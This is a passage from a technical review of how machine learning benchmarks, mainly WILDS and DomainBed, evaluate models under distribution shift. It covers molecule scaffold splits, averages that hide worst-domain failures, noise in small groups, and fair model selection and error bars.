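Koh and colleagues think that 7.2 points probably understates the gap. Some molecules in the random test set are the only ones with their scaffold, so the model has not trained on any molecule that shares it, just as in the official test. The split sizes imply that such molecules make up 14% to 17% of the dataset. If AP were a simple average over molecules and these molecules scored 27.2, as in the official test, the rest of the random test set would score about 35.7. The gap between familiar and new scaffolds would then be about 8.5 points. AP is not a simple average, so this is only a rough guide to how much 7.2 understates the gap.

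The gap could also be too large if molecules with rare scaffolds are harder to predict regardless of the training data. Similar positive rates do not rule this out.

### Whether scaffold splits are hard enough

Two different scaffolds can be nearly identical. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024), in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance*, give the example of benzene and pyridine, six-atom rings that differ in a single atom. A scaffold split can put all the molecules with a benzene scaffold in the training set and all those with a pyridine scaffold in the test set, even if their side chains match. Guo et al. argue that this makes the test too easy, because real screening libraries contain molecules that are much less similar to the training data.

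They tested this on 60 datasets, each recording how strongly molecules inhibit the growth of one cancer cell line. The journal version, *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2025), compares four models and four splits of 33,118 molecules. Butina clustering groups molecules with similar structural features. The UMAP split compresses those features into fewer dimensions, then forms seven clusters. Both methods use whole clusters as the test set.

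The table gives the average similarity between a test molecule and its closest training molecule, where 1 means the two share all their recorded features. It also gives the hit rate for a neural network called Transformer-CNN, averaged over three of the seven test sets. The hit rate is the share of actives among the 100 molecules the network ranks highest.

| Split | Similarity to closest training molecule | Hit rate |
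|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 | 67.7% |
| Scaffold | 0.625 | 64.5% |
| Butina clusters | 0.417 | 43.6% |
| UMAP clusters | 0.375 | 33.3% |

On both measures, the scaffold split is much closer to the random split than to the UMAP clusters. The split also changed which model looked best. On one line of breast cancer cells, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) had a hit rate of 97% with the random split, compared with 94% for GEM, a pretrained graph neural network. With the UMAP clusters, GEM had a hit rate of 67% and the random forest had 43%.

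The study also found a correlation of only 0.37 between ROC area and hit rate across 300 sets of GEM's predictions, and Guo and colleagues conclude that ROC area can't identify the models with the best hit rates. But all 300 sets come from one type of model, and they span 60 cell lines. The number of actives in a cell line affects hit rate but not ROC area, so differences between cell lines could weaken the correlation. Better evidence comes from a comparison on a single cell line with Butina clusters, where the random forest and GEM had similar ROC areas but their hit rates differed by 12 points.

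Other studies disagree about how a harder split affects the ranking of models. In *WelQrate* (2024), complex graph models tended to lose their advantage under a scaffold split, whereas GEM gained an advantage under the UMAP split. In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026), the ranking of methods for choosing HIV candidates hardly changed between random and scaffold splits (rank correlation 0.964).

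A harder split is not always more realistic. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work by Sheridan, who found that splits with very dissimilar test molecules give overly pessimistic estimates. Training on older molecules and testing on newer ones gave estimates closest to later performance in practice, but most public benchmarks lack the dates needed to do this. The survey also relays Walters's objections to UMAP splits, which are that UMAP's compression keeps only part of the information about similarity and that clusters of very unequal size can make scores less stable.

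Reimer and colleagues argue that scaffold and UMAP splits are often little harder than random ones. They compared the splits on 34 combinations of dataset and model, drawn from eight datasets. After correcting for multiple tests, they found significant differences between scaffold and random splits in only five combinations, and between UMAP and random splits in only five.

These counts are weak evidence that the splits are equally hard. The researchers made five splits of each kind. If each split gives one score, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.008, which the correction multiplies by 34, to 0.27, so no difference could be significant. All the significant results come from one neural network, Chemprop, for which the researchers presumably counted several runs per split. The median scores suggest that scaffold and UMAP splits are harder than random ones, since the median is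 worse than with a random split in 29 of the 34 combinations for scaffold splits and in 30 for UMAP splits.

Guo and colleagues measure each test molecule's similarity to the closest training molecule, whereas Reimer and colleagues average similarity over all pairs of training and test molecules. Suppose a test molecule has one near-copy among 1,000 unrelated training molecules. The near-copy hardly changes the average, but it may be enough for a model to get the prediction right. Similarity to the closest training molecule is therefore the better measure of this kind of leak.

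Reimer and colleagues do make a good case against judging a split by how badly models do on it. By that standard, a model that handled unfamiliar molecules perfectly would make every split look easy. They also found that scaffold splits resemble random ones more closely when there are fewer molecules per scaffold, with a rank correlation of −0.88 across the eight datasets. Keeping scaffolds together changes little when most have only one molecule. One of the eight datasets covers the blood-brain barrier. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) counts 1,102 scaffolds in its version of the data, 843 of them with a single molecule.

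OGB-MolPCBA averages 3.6 molecules per scaffold, but this finding does not apply to it directly. Reimer and colleagues assigned scaffolds to the training and test sets at random, whereas OGB-MolPCBA reserves the rarest scaffolds for testing. Its scaffold split is clearly harder for ERM than a random split, but how much harder depends on the property being predicted. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), moving from a random to a scaffold split raised the error by 83% for one property and only 4% for another. The mean over 128 assays could hide similar differences.

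Results can also vary between scaffold splits of the same data. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) tested a method that predicts a set of labels for each molecule, which should include the right label at a chosen rate. Over ten scaffold splits, the share of minority-class molecules whose set included the right label ranged from 38% to 80%. OGB-MolPCBA has one fixed split, and the standard deviation of 0.3 points for ERM covers only repeated training on that split. Calculating AP separately for test molecules with close and distant relatives in the training set would show how much the score depends on near-copies. Both groups would be large enough to score, unlike the individual scaffolds.

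## What averages over domains hide

A model for satellite images can work well in four regions of the world, fail in the fifth, and still have acceptable accuracy over all images. Whether a reader notices the failure depends on how the score combines the regions.

### Four summaries of the same results

Suppose a test set has $D$ domains. Domain $d$ has $n_d$ examples, and the model gets a share $a_d$ of them right. There are two natural averages:

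$$\text{average over examples} = \frac{\sum_d n_d\,a_d}{\sum_d n_d}, \qquad \text{domain average} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d a_d$$

Large domains dominate the average over examples, while the domain average weights all domains equally. The other two summaries cover only the domains where the model does badly. The worst-domain score is the lowest $a_d$, and a low percentile is a less extreme measure. For example, about a tenth of the domains have an accuracy below the 10th percentile.

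The table gives these summaries for ERM on three datasets. The GlobalWheat figures are calculated from the scores Koh and colleagues report for each image session in the half of the test set used for their mixed-to-test comparison.

| Dataset | Domains | Average over examples | Domain average | 10th percentile | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 5 regions | 53.0 | 51.6 | Too few domains | 32.3 |
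| GlobalWheat | 21 image sessions | 47.9 | 49.6 | 29.0 | 16.0 |
| Amazon | 1,334 reviewers | 71.9 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 12.0 |

On Amazon the two averages are equal because every test reviewer has exactly 75 reviews. On GlobalWheat they differ by 1.7 points, partly because some of the hardest sessions have many images.

The domain average also depends on what counts as a domain. Averaging the wheat sessions within each country and then averaging the four countries raises the score from 49.6 to 56.0. The only Canadian session, which scores 77.1, then makes up a quarter of the average instead of one twenty-first.

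The best summary depends on the use. Someone who will run the model on images much like the test set needs the average over examples. An ecologist about to set up one new camera needs the domain average, since nobody knows which kind of place it will resemble. A company that wants nine out of ten customers to get decent results needs the 10th percentile.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar choice for training, where a method can minimise the average loss over domains, the loss in the worst domain, or a quantile of the losses. If old and new domains are random draws from the same source, a model with a good quantile should do well in a new domain with roughly the chosen probability. That assumption is reasonable for Amazon, where the WILDS group assigned reviewers to the splits at random, but it makes no sense for FMoW, whose five regions cover the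 whole world. With only five values, the 10th percentile also depends on how it is calculated, and two common conventions give 32.3 and 41.5.

Some WILDS datasets offer no real choice between the four summaries. Camelyon17 has a single test hospital, so all four are equal, and each test scaffold in OGB-MolPCBA has only one molecule. Macro F1 on iWildCam averages over species, so it does not show how performance differs between cameras.

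### Africa in the satellite images

These are ERM's accuracies on FMoW by region:

| Region | Before 2013 (ID test) | From 2016 (OOD test) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |
| Mean of the regions | 63.5 | 51.6 | −11.9 |

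The average over images falls by 6.7 points, which could be mistaken for a moderate loss in every region. Africa has little influence on this average because it supplies few of the images, roughly one in nine judging by the scores. If the model had done as well in Africa as elsewhere, the average would have been less than three points higher. The domain average gives Africa more weight, but a reader who saw only that figure, 51.6, could not tell that one region scores 32.3.

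The failure appears only when the shifts in time and region combine. Before 2013, Africa has the second-highest accuracy of the five regions, so a change of region alone does not cause the failure. The passage of time alone lowers accuracy far less in the other regions. The problem is already visible in the validation images from 2013 to 2015. Average accuracy on these images is only 1.7 points lower than on the ID validation set (59.5% against 61.2%), but worst-region accuracy is 10.3 points lower (48.9% against 59.2%).

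Koh and colleagues think the cause is partly that Africa has a different mix of labels, with many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities. This does not explain why the model did so well there before 2013. They found no comparably large change in the labels over time, but a comparison that pools all regions could miss a change confined to Africa. A lack of training images cannot be the whole explanation, because Oceania also has few and the model does well there. They also found no sharp change in accuracy when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014.

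In the mixed-to-test comparison, accuracy in the worst region rises to 48.6%, while the average rises only from 53.0% to 57.4%, so the newer images are not simply too hard. Koh and colleagues see no large difference between regions in this result, but the worst region is still 8.8 points below the average, compared with 1.4 points before 2013. Something besides the time shift may therefore be lowering its accuracy, possibly a shortage of recent images from that region.

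A method can raise average accuracy without raising accuracy in the worst region. In the FMoW experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the version of LADDER that weights all its classifiers equally was 3.0 points more accurate than ERM over all images and 3.1 points more accurate in the mean over regions, but 0.2 points less accurate in the worst region. The full method gained 3.5 points over all images and 0.8 points in the worst region. The worst-region gain was smaller than ERM's standard deviation between runs there, which was 1.9 points.

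### A pooled score above all its parts

A correlation over pooled data can be higher than the correlation in every group, whereas an average of accuracies always lies between the lowest and the highest. On PovertyMap, ERM's predictions for new countries have a correlation of 0.78 with measured wealth over all places, but 0.59 among urban places and 0.46 among rural places.

The pooled figure is higher because towns are richer than the countryside, so a model can raise it a lot by recognising towns. On the wealth index, the urban mean is above zero in all 23 countries, while the rural mean is below zero in most of them.

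Suppose that half of the places are urban, with a mean wealth of +1, and half are rural, with a mean of −1. Within each type of area, wealth has a standard deviation of 1. The predictions have the same means and standard deviations, and their correlation with wealth is 0.5 within each type. Over all places, the difference between town and country adds 1 to the covariance and the differences within each type add 0.5. The variance of both wealth and predictions is 1 + 1 = 2, so

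$$\text{pooled correlation} = \frac{1 + 0.5}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.75$$

A model that predicted +1 for every town and −1 for every village would reach 0.71, although its predictions would not distinguish poor villages from rich ones.

Pooling also makes the effect of the shift look smaller. When the test countries are left out of the training set, the pooled correlation falls by 0.05, from 0.83 to 0.78, while the rural correlation falls by 0.14, from 0.60 to 0.46. WILDS therefore scores each model on the lower of its urban and rural correlations. The official result is 0.45 rather than 0.46 because Koh and colleagues take the lower value in each of the five folds before averaging, and the rural value is not always the lower one.

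The lower correlation also has weaknesses. It would not change if the model overestimated the wealth of every place by the same amount, even though an aid programme with a fixed poverty line would then miss many poor villages. It also depends on how much wealth varies. Suppose each prediction is the true wealth plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If wealth also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71, but if wealth has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.45. The rural correlation could therefore be low because villages have similar wealth, even if the model's errors are no larger there than in urban areas.

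### Rankings that reverse

On CivilComments, ERM classifies 92.2% of the test comments correctly and Group DRO 89.9%. In the worst group, ERM gets 56.0% right and Group DRO 70.0%. Both differences are more than seven times their standard error over five training runs, so each method really is better by one of the two measures.

The worst-case score can depend on a tiny group. ERM correctly classifies only 57.4% of the toxic comments about "other religions" (those besides Christianity and Islam), but these make up just 520 of the 133,782 comments in the test set. Classifying all 520 correctly would raise average accuracy by 0.17 points. Group DRO misclassifies about 3,100 more comments than ERM over the whole test set.

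One way to choose between the methods is to decide how much the worst case should count. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, propose a mixture of this kind for training. If losses have no upper limit, the worst possible loss can be infinite for every model, and minimising it gives no guidance. Their method limits the worst case to a region that contains most of the data, and then minimises

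$$(1 - \varepsilon) \times \text{average loss} + \varepsilon \times \text{worst loss}$$

The same formula works for test scores. On CivilComments, Group DRO scores higher than ERM when $\varepsilon$, the weight given to the worst group, is more than about 0.14. Plain reweighting, which samples toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, does almost as well as Group DRO, with 69.2% in the worst group and 89.8% on average.

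Averages can also hide failures within a single identity. The next table shows results for a version of Group DRO that balances only toxic and non-toxic comments. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and the group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic: comments | Non-toxic: accuracy | Toxic: comments | Toxic: accuracy | Accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 88.4 | 2,203 | 75.1 | 86.4 |
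| Female | 14,179 | 90.0 | 2,270 | 73.7 | 87.8 |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 76.0 | 1,216 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| Christian | 12,101 | 92.6 | 1,260 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 80.7 | 1,627 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 87.4 | 520 | 72.0 | 85.1 |
| Black | 3,335 | 72.2 | 1,537 | 79.6 | 74.5 |
| White | 5,723 | 73.4 | 2,246 | 78.8 | 74.9 |

Koh and colleagues split the comments about each of the eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. They do this because two identities can have the same accuracy even if the model wrongly flags non-toxic comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other. The model's accuracy is highest for comments that mention Christians, because 91% of them are non-toxic and the model classifies those well, but its accuracy on the toxic 9% is the lowest of the 16 groups. It makes the opposite error on comments that mention Black identity,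 wrongly flagging 28% of the non-toxic ones.

This model is 90.2% accurate over all comments, but its mean accuracy over the 16 groups is 78.4%. The second figure leaves out the many comments that mention none of the identities.

Similar reversals occur outside WILDS. PACS has four kinds of picture, and researchers test on each in turn after training on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues report an average of 85.2% for DynMoE, a network that combines several specialised parts, and 83.8% for ERM. DynMoE is ahead on paintings, cartoons and photos but scores 71.7% on sketches, against ERM's 77.1%. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares two detectors of fake news on Chinese social media that are almost level on average, at 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% in their weakest subject areas.

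### From 16 to 77 in one average

GlobalWheat's average over domains is 49.6, but scores for individual sessions range from 16.0 in Arizona to 77.1 in Saskatoon. Only nine of the 21 sessions score between 40 and 60, so a breeder who expected about 50 at a new site would often be far off.

The standard deviation published with the score, 1.9 points, measures only the variation between training runs. The standard deviation across the 21 sessions is 16.8 points.

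*DGSAM* (2025) recommends reporting the spread across domains alongside the average, because a high average can come mainly from test domains that resemble the training data. This is sensible as long as nobody treats a small spread as a goal in itself, since a model that scored 16.0 in every session would have no spread.

Scores on individual domains also need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. *DGSAM* finds that SAGM, an earlier method, barely improves on ERM for cartoons and sketches, the PACS domains where ERM is weakest. Nguyen and colleagues report SAGM's largest gains on those same two domains, with 4.7 points on cartoons and 3.9 on sketches. SAGM's standard deviation on sketches is 3.2 points, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

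### Difficult groups and noisy labels

Worst-case scores reveal failures like the one in Africa because good results in one group can't offset bad results in another. If the list of groups is complete, the worst-case accuracy is also a lower limit for accuracy on any mixture of those groups. But a low score in one group can have causes other than a distribution shift.

GlobalWheat's official metric doesn't use the worst session's score because some sessions are harder than others. The Arizona session with a score of 16.0, for example, is also the hardest for a model that trains on some of its images. A method that removed the whole effect of the shift could still score lowest on this session.

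Label noise has a similar effect. If 20% of the labels in one group are wrong and the model's predictions are all correct, its measured accuracy there is 80%. Improvements in other groups cannot raise the worst-group score above 80%. Koh and colleagues suspect that annotators disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. They could not check how well a model would do if it trained on one identity alone, because there were too few comments to train a good model. Comments that mention Black identity, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data.

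It would help to compare each group's score with the score a model can reach on that group, instead of with other groups' scores. For GlobalWheat, this changes which session looks worst. The largest gap between the mixed-to-test and OOD scores is 31.0 points, in the other Arizona session, where accuracy falls from 48.9 to 17.9. However, this comparison needs labelled training data from every domain.

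A worst-group score also depends on how the groups are defined. WILDS merges several identities in CivilComments to make the groups larger. Its "other religions" group, for instance, includes Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist. A model could fail on one of these identities but do well on the rest, and the failure might not show in the group's score. It could also fail on comments that mention two identities, which are too rare in the test set for a reliable score.

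Improving accuracy on the worst group can also reduce it on another. When Koh and colleagues used Group DRO, CORAL and IRM to focus training on comments that mention Black identity, accuracy on those comments rose slightly, but accuracy on harmless comments that mention LGBTQ identity fell.

Worst-group accuracy is also awkward for theory. It depends on a single group, so its response to the training data changes abruptly when a different group becomes the worst. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how the mix of groups in the training data affects accuracy. To avoid the abrupt changes, they base their derivation on the plain mean of the group accuracies, which they call adjusted accuracy. In their experiments, both measures led to similar advice about which groups need more data.

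### Small groups

For a group of $n$ independent examples with accuracy $a$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The binomial standard error is 2.2 points for the 57.4% accuracy on the 520 toxic comments about other religions, and 0.07 points for ERM's average accuracy over the whole test set.

Taking the minimum biases the result downward, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has lowered. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on each of 16 groups, with 500 comments in each. The lowest of the 16 observed accuracies would then be about 66% on average. It would be lower still with more groups or fewer comments in each.

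Small domains also make a domain average noisy. One GlobalWheat session in Australia has 16 test images, and 88% of them show no wheat heads. An empty image scores 100 if the model draws no boxes and 0 if it draws any. One stray box in an empty image can change the session's score by 6.25 points and the official average over 21 sessions by 0.3.

### What chance does to the Amazon score

On Amazon, chance alone would put some reviewers below the average, because each has only 75 test reviews. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for everyone, the number of correct predictions per reviewer would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 75 × 0.719 = 53.9 and a standard deviation of

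$$\sqrt{75 \times 0.719 \times 0.281} = 3.9$$

A standard deviation of 3.9 reviews out of 75 is 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. A tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the 10th percentile is 71.9 − 1.28 × 5.2 = 65.2%. Using the binomial distribution instead of the bell curve gives 49 correct reviews out of 75, or 65.3%, and Koh and colleagues put the figure at 65.4%.

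The observed 53.8% is far lower. Chance alone would produce a gap of 6.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile, but it does not account for 6.5 of the actual 18.1 points, because independent sources of variation add up as squares. If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 18.1 points implies a standard deviation of 14.1. Real differences between reviewers then have a standard deviation of

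$$\sqrt{14.1^2 - 5.2^2} = 13.1$$

With unlimited reviews per person, the 10th percentile would be about 55%, so chance lowers the score by only a point or so.

The gap is almost as large among reviewers who are also in the training set, at 17.4 points (74.7% on average and 57.3% at the 10th percentile). The two shifts hardly make each other worse, unlike on FMoW.

Comparing methods is harder. One review out of 75 is 1.33 points, so a reviewer's accuracy can be 53.3% or 54.7% but nothing in between. The published averages and standard deviations allow one to work out how many reviews were correct at the 10th percentile in each run, assuming three runs per method:

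| Method | Average accuracy | 10th percentile | Correct reviews out of 75 in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9 | 53.8 (0.8) | 40, 40, 41 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 (0.0) | 40, 40, 40 |
| CORAL | 71.1 | 52.9 (0.8) | 39, 40, 40 |
| IRM | 70.5 | 52.4 (0.8) | 39, 39, 40 |
| ERM, reweighted classes | 68.6 | 52.0 (0.0) | 39, 39, 39 |

ERM leads Group DRO on the official score because of a single extra review in one run. Group DRO's standard deviation is 0.0 because the variation between runs was too small to reach the next step, so it doesn't show that the score is precise. Average accuracy has much finer steps and separates the two methods by 1.9 points, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5.

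A different sample of 1,334 reviewers would move the 10th percentile by roughly another 0.7 points. This variation matters less when two methods are tested on the same reviewers, as they are here, but it limits how well the score predicts results for new customers.

### Cameras with a handful of photos

The number of photos per camera varies so much on iWildCam that a worst-camera score is almost useless. Jiang and colleagues call it "extremely brittle", since some test cameras have only a few photos and one mistake can decide the result. In their experiments, the worst-camera score was 0.00% for every method.

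They therefore keep only cameras with at least 50 test photos, calculate the accuracy at each, and average these with equal weight. The rule keeps 35 of the 48 test cameras and 42,477 of the 42,791 photos. The 13 removed cameras average about 24 photos each.

Small samples are only part of the problem. Among the 35 larger cameras, every method's lowest accuracy was between 0% and 2%. On average, ERM got every photo wrong at 1.4 of these cameras per run. A model with a true accuracy of 10% would miss 50 independent photos in a row only about once in 200 times. Photos from one burst are not independent, so such misses can be more common than this, but near-zero scores for every method probably reflect real failures at some cameras. An ecologist would want to know about these failures, but the filtered average doesn't show them.

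The filtered score is an average over domains, so it does not replace a worst-case measure. A low percentile across cameras would come closer, and it would not depend on a single camera. The filtered score also changes with the minimum number of photos required per camera. LADDER scores 51.5% with a minimum of 25, 50.0% with 50, 47.8% with 100 and 51.6% with 200. These differences are larger than LADDER's 0.5-point lead over ARM-CML at the chosen minimum. Over all photos, LADDER leads by 7.6 points, so most of its advantage comes from cameras with many photos.

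### Averages across datasets

Averaging a method's ten WILDS scores into one number mixes macro F1, accuracy, average precision and a correlation. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. ERM's ten official OOD scores average 46.5 if PovertyMap's correlation is written as 45, and 42.0 if it is written as 0.45.

Missing results can change how methods rank on average. Koh and colleagues report no GlobalWheat scores for CORAL or IRM, because neither method is easy to adapt to object detection. With the correlation counted as a percentage, Group DRO averages 44.5 over ten datasets and CORAL averages 44.3 over nine. On the nine datasets with scores for both, CORAL leads by 44.3 to 44.1.

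One dataset can also outweigh several others. Group DRO scores below ERM on nine of the ten datasets, losing 34 points in total, but its 14-point gain in the worst group of CivilComments offsets much of that loss. The overall averages don't show that Group DRO helps with only one kind of shift.

Averaging each method's rank across datasets avoids mixing units but ignores the size of the differences. ERM's lead over Group DRO counts as one place in the ranking on both RxRx1 and Amazon. The lead is 6.9 points on RxRx1, where the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, but half a point on Amazon, where one review decided the order.

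### Scores for every domain

A fuller report would give each domain's score, the number of examples behind it and an uncertainty interval. For FMoW, this takes five rows in a table. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, reports a score with a 95% interval for each of its three domains, and the standard deviation across them. A standard deviation based on only three values is rough, and the separate scores are more useful.

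Repeated training runs show when a lead is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), for example, the three best methods on one dataset of videos with sound score between 70.2% and 71.0%, with standard deviations of about one point. Error estimates should also account for the choice of test domains. If the 21 wheat sessions were a random sample of all fields, their average would have a standard error of 16.8/√21 = 3.7 points, about twice the standard deviation between training runs. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several sessions come from the same place.

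When a dataset has thousands of domains, a chart can replace the table. Koh and colleagues plot the accuracies for all the Amazon test reviewers next to the distribution that chance alone would produce. The plot shows a long tail of reviewers for whom accuracy is low, and chance explains little of that tail.

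## How models are chosen and what makes a comparison fair

Researchers who train a neural network must choose settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the weight of any penalty. They usually try several combinations and keep the model that scores highest on a validation set, a step called model selection. This is unusually hard in domain generalisation because researchers have no validation data from the test domains and must decide what to use instead.

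Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much depends on that decision. They built DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image datasets and nine training methods, and selected models in three ways. Training-domain validation holds back 20% of the data from each training domain. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn, averages the model's scores on the omitted domains, and then retrains it on all the training domains with the best settings. Oracle selection uses data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods, but it gives an idea of what better selection could achieve.

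The table gives average accuracy on new domains over the seven datasets:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

ERM's average varies by 5.1 points across the columns, while no method beats ERM by more than one point within any column. If a paper used oracle selection for IRM but took its ERM score from another paper that used training-domain validation, IRM would seem to lead by 2.2 points. With training-domain validation for both, IRM trails by 1.0 point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, and they ask researchers to label oracle results as such.

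### The WILDS protocol

Koh and colleagues selected their baseline models in four steps:

1. They trained ERM with one combination of settings. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they calculated the dataset's official metric on the OOD validation set, and they kept the epoch with the best score. This is called early stopping.
2. They repeated this with other combinations and kept the one whose best epoch scored highest.
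3. They generally used the same settings for the other methods. For CORAL they also tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, and for IRM 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Group DRO has a step size, which controls how quickly it shifts its attention to the worst domain, and they left this at its default of 0.01.
4. They trained the chosen model several times and reported the mean score on the OOD test set.

This procedure favours ERM, because all the methods share the settings that suit ERM best. At a penalty weight of 1,000, for example, the penalty can dominate the loss, and a learning rate that works for ERM may be far too high. The lists of penalty weights also have no value near zero, where CORAL and IRM would be almost the same as ERM. On the RxRx1 validation set, IRM scores 5.6% and ERM 19.4%. If the list had included a small enough weight, that weight would almost certainly have been selected on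 validation accuracy, and IRM's test score would have been much closer to ERM's.

The small batches may put CORAL at a further disadvantage. A network learns from one batch of examples at a time, and Koh and colleagues kept the batch size the same for all methods. By default, batches for CORAL and IRM had eight examples per domain, so CORAL had to estimate the covariance of hundreds of features from eight examples.

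Early stopping helps Group DRO. If training continues until the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all the training domains, and no worst domain is left for the method to concentrate on.

ERM ignores domain labels in training but still benefits from them in this protocol, because setting aside a validation set of new cameras requires knowing which camera took each photo. A similar issue arises in subpopulation shift, where choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy requires group labels. By the strict standard of *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), this would count as oracle selection for any method that claims to work without group labels. The paper also cites evidence that choosing by average accuracy instead can make results much worse, so a method that needs no group labels in training may still need them in validation.

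A fairer procedure is to give every method the same amount of tuning. DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the 2026 benchmark for data such as video with sound, tries the default settings and ten random combinations for each method and dataset, and selects by training-domain validation. It concludes that specialised methods gain only marginally over ERM, but in its results the gain is sometimes large. The best method leads ERM by 1.0 point in sentiment analysis (66.6% against 65.6%) and by 8.3 points in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%).

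### Replicates and error bars

Most WILDS results are averages over three replicates, each with a different random seed. Koh and colleagues used ten replicates for Camelyon17 and five for CivilComments. For PovertyMap, the replicates are the five folds.

The figures in brackets after WILDS scores are standard deviations, which measure how much single runs differ. DomainBed instead reports the standard error, which measures how uncertain the mean is. For $n$ independent runs with standard deviation $s$,

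$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On Camelyon17, ERM has a mean accuracy of 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs, so the standard error is 6.4/√10 = 2.0 points. A single new run could easily differ from the mean by six points, but the mean of another ten runs would probably be within a few points of this one. Standard deviations and standard errors are easy to confuse. DomainBed gives ERM's accuracy on PACS as 85.7 ± 0.5, where 0.5 is the standard error over three repetitions and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9.

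DomainBed's error bars also account for more sources of randomness than those in WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, with new random settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They wanted to know whether a method had won only because its search happened to find good settings. The WILDS replicates use settings that are already fixed, so their standard deviations don't include variation from the search.

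Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the calculated value. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), which includes the same molecule dataset, requires ten seeds where WILDS requires three. At ERM's standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error is 0.17 with three runs and 0.09 with ten.

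The number is low because training takes a long time. According to the WILDS documentation, one ERM run on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor takes about 2 hours on Camelyon17, 7 on iWildCam and 15 on OGB-MolPCBA. Running all the replicates for the ten datasets takes about 234 hours, or ten days on one processor, before any tuning.

PovertyMap's standard deviations mean something different. Some folds have harder test countries than others, which raises or lowers the scores of all methods together. This variation enters every method's standard deviation, but it largely cancels out when two methods are compared on the same folds. Here is an invented example:

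| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.450 | 0.054 |
| Method B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.430 | 0.051 |
| A minus B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

Someone who saw only the means and standard deviations of A and B would calculate a standard error of 0.033 for the difference and dismiss the lead of 0.020 as noise. But Method A is ahead in every fold, and the standard error calculated from the five differences is only 0.003. (That is somewhat too small, because the folds share many training countries and are not fully independent.)

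In the real results, ERM scores 0.45 and Group DRO 0.39, both with a standard deviation of 0.06. Without the scores for each fold, we can't tell whether ERM's lead is consistent across folds or comes mostly from one of them.

### Validating on familiar or new domains

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the OOD validation set is a better guide than the ID validation set. These are ERM's scores on the OOD test set, with standard deviations in brackets:

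| Dataset | Settings chosen on ID validation | Settings chosen on OOD validation |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| FMoW | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

(The FMoW and PovertyMap scores in the last column differ slightly from the official 32.3 and 0.45.)

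OOD validation is ahead on three datasets and level on the other three. With the usual number of replicates, the lead is 1.8 times its standard error on Camelyon17, 1.7 times on FMoW and 1.5 times on iWildCam. None of these results is conclusive alone, though all three favour OOD validation. Koh and colleagues fairly describe OOD validation as giving comparable or higher scores.

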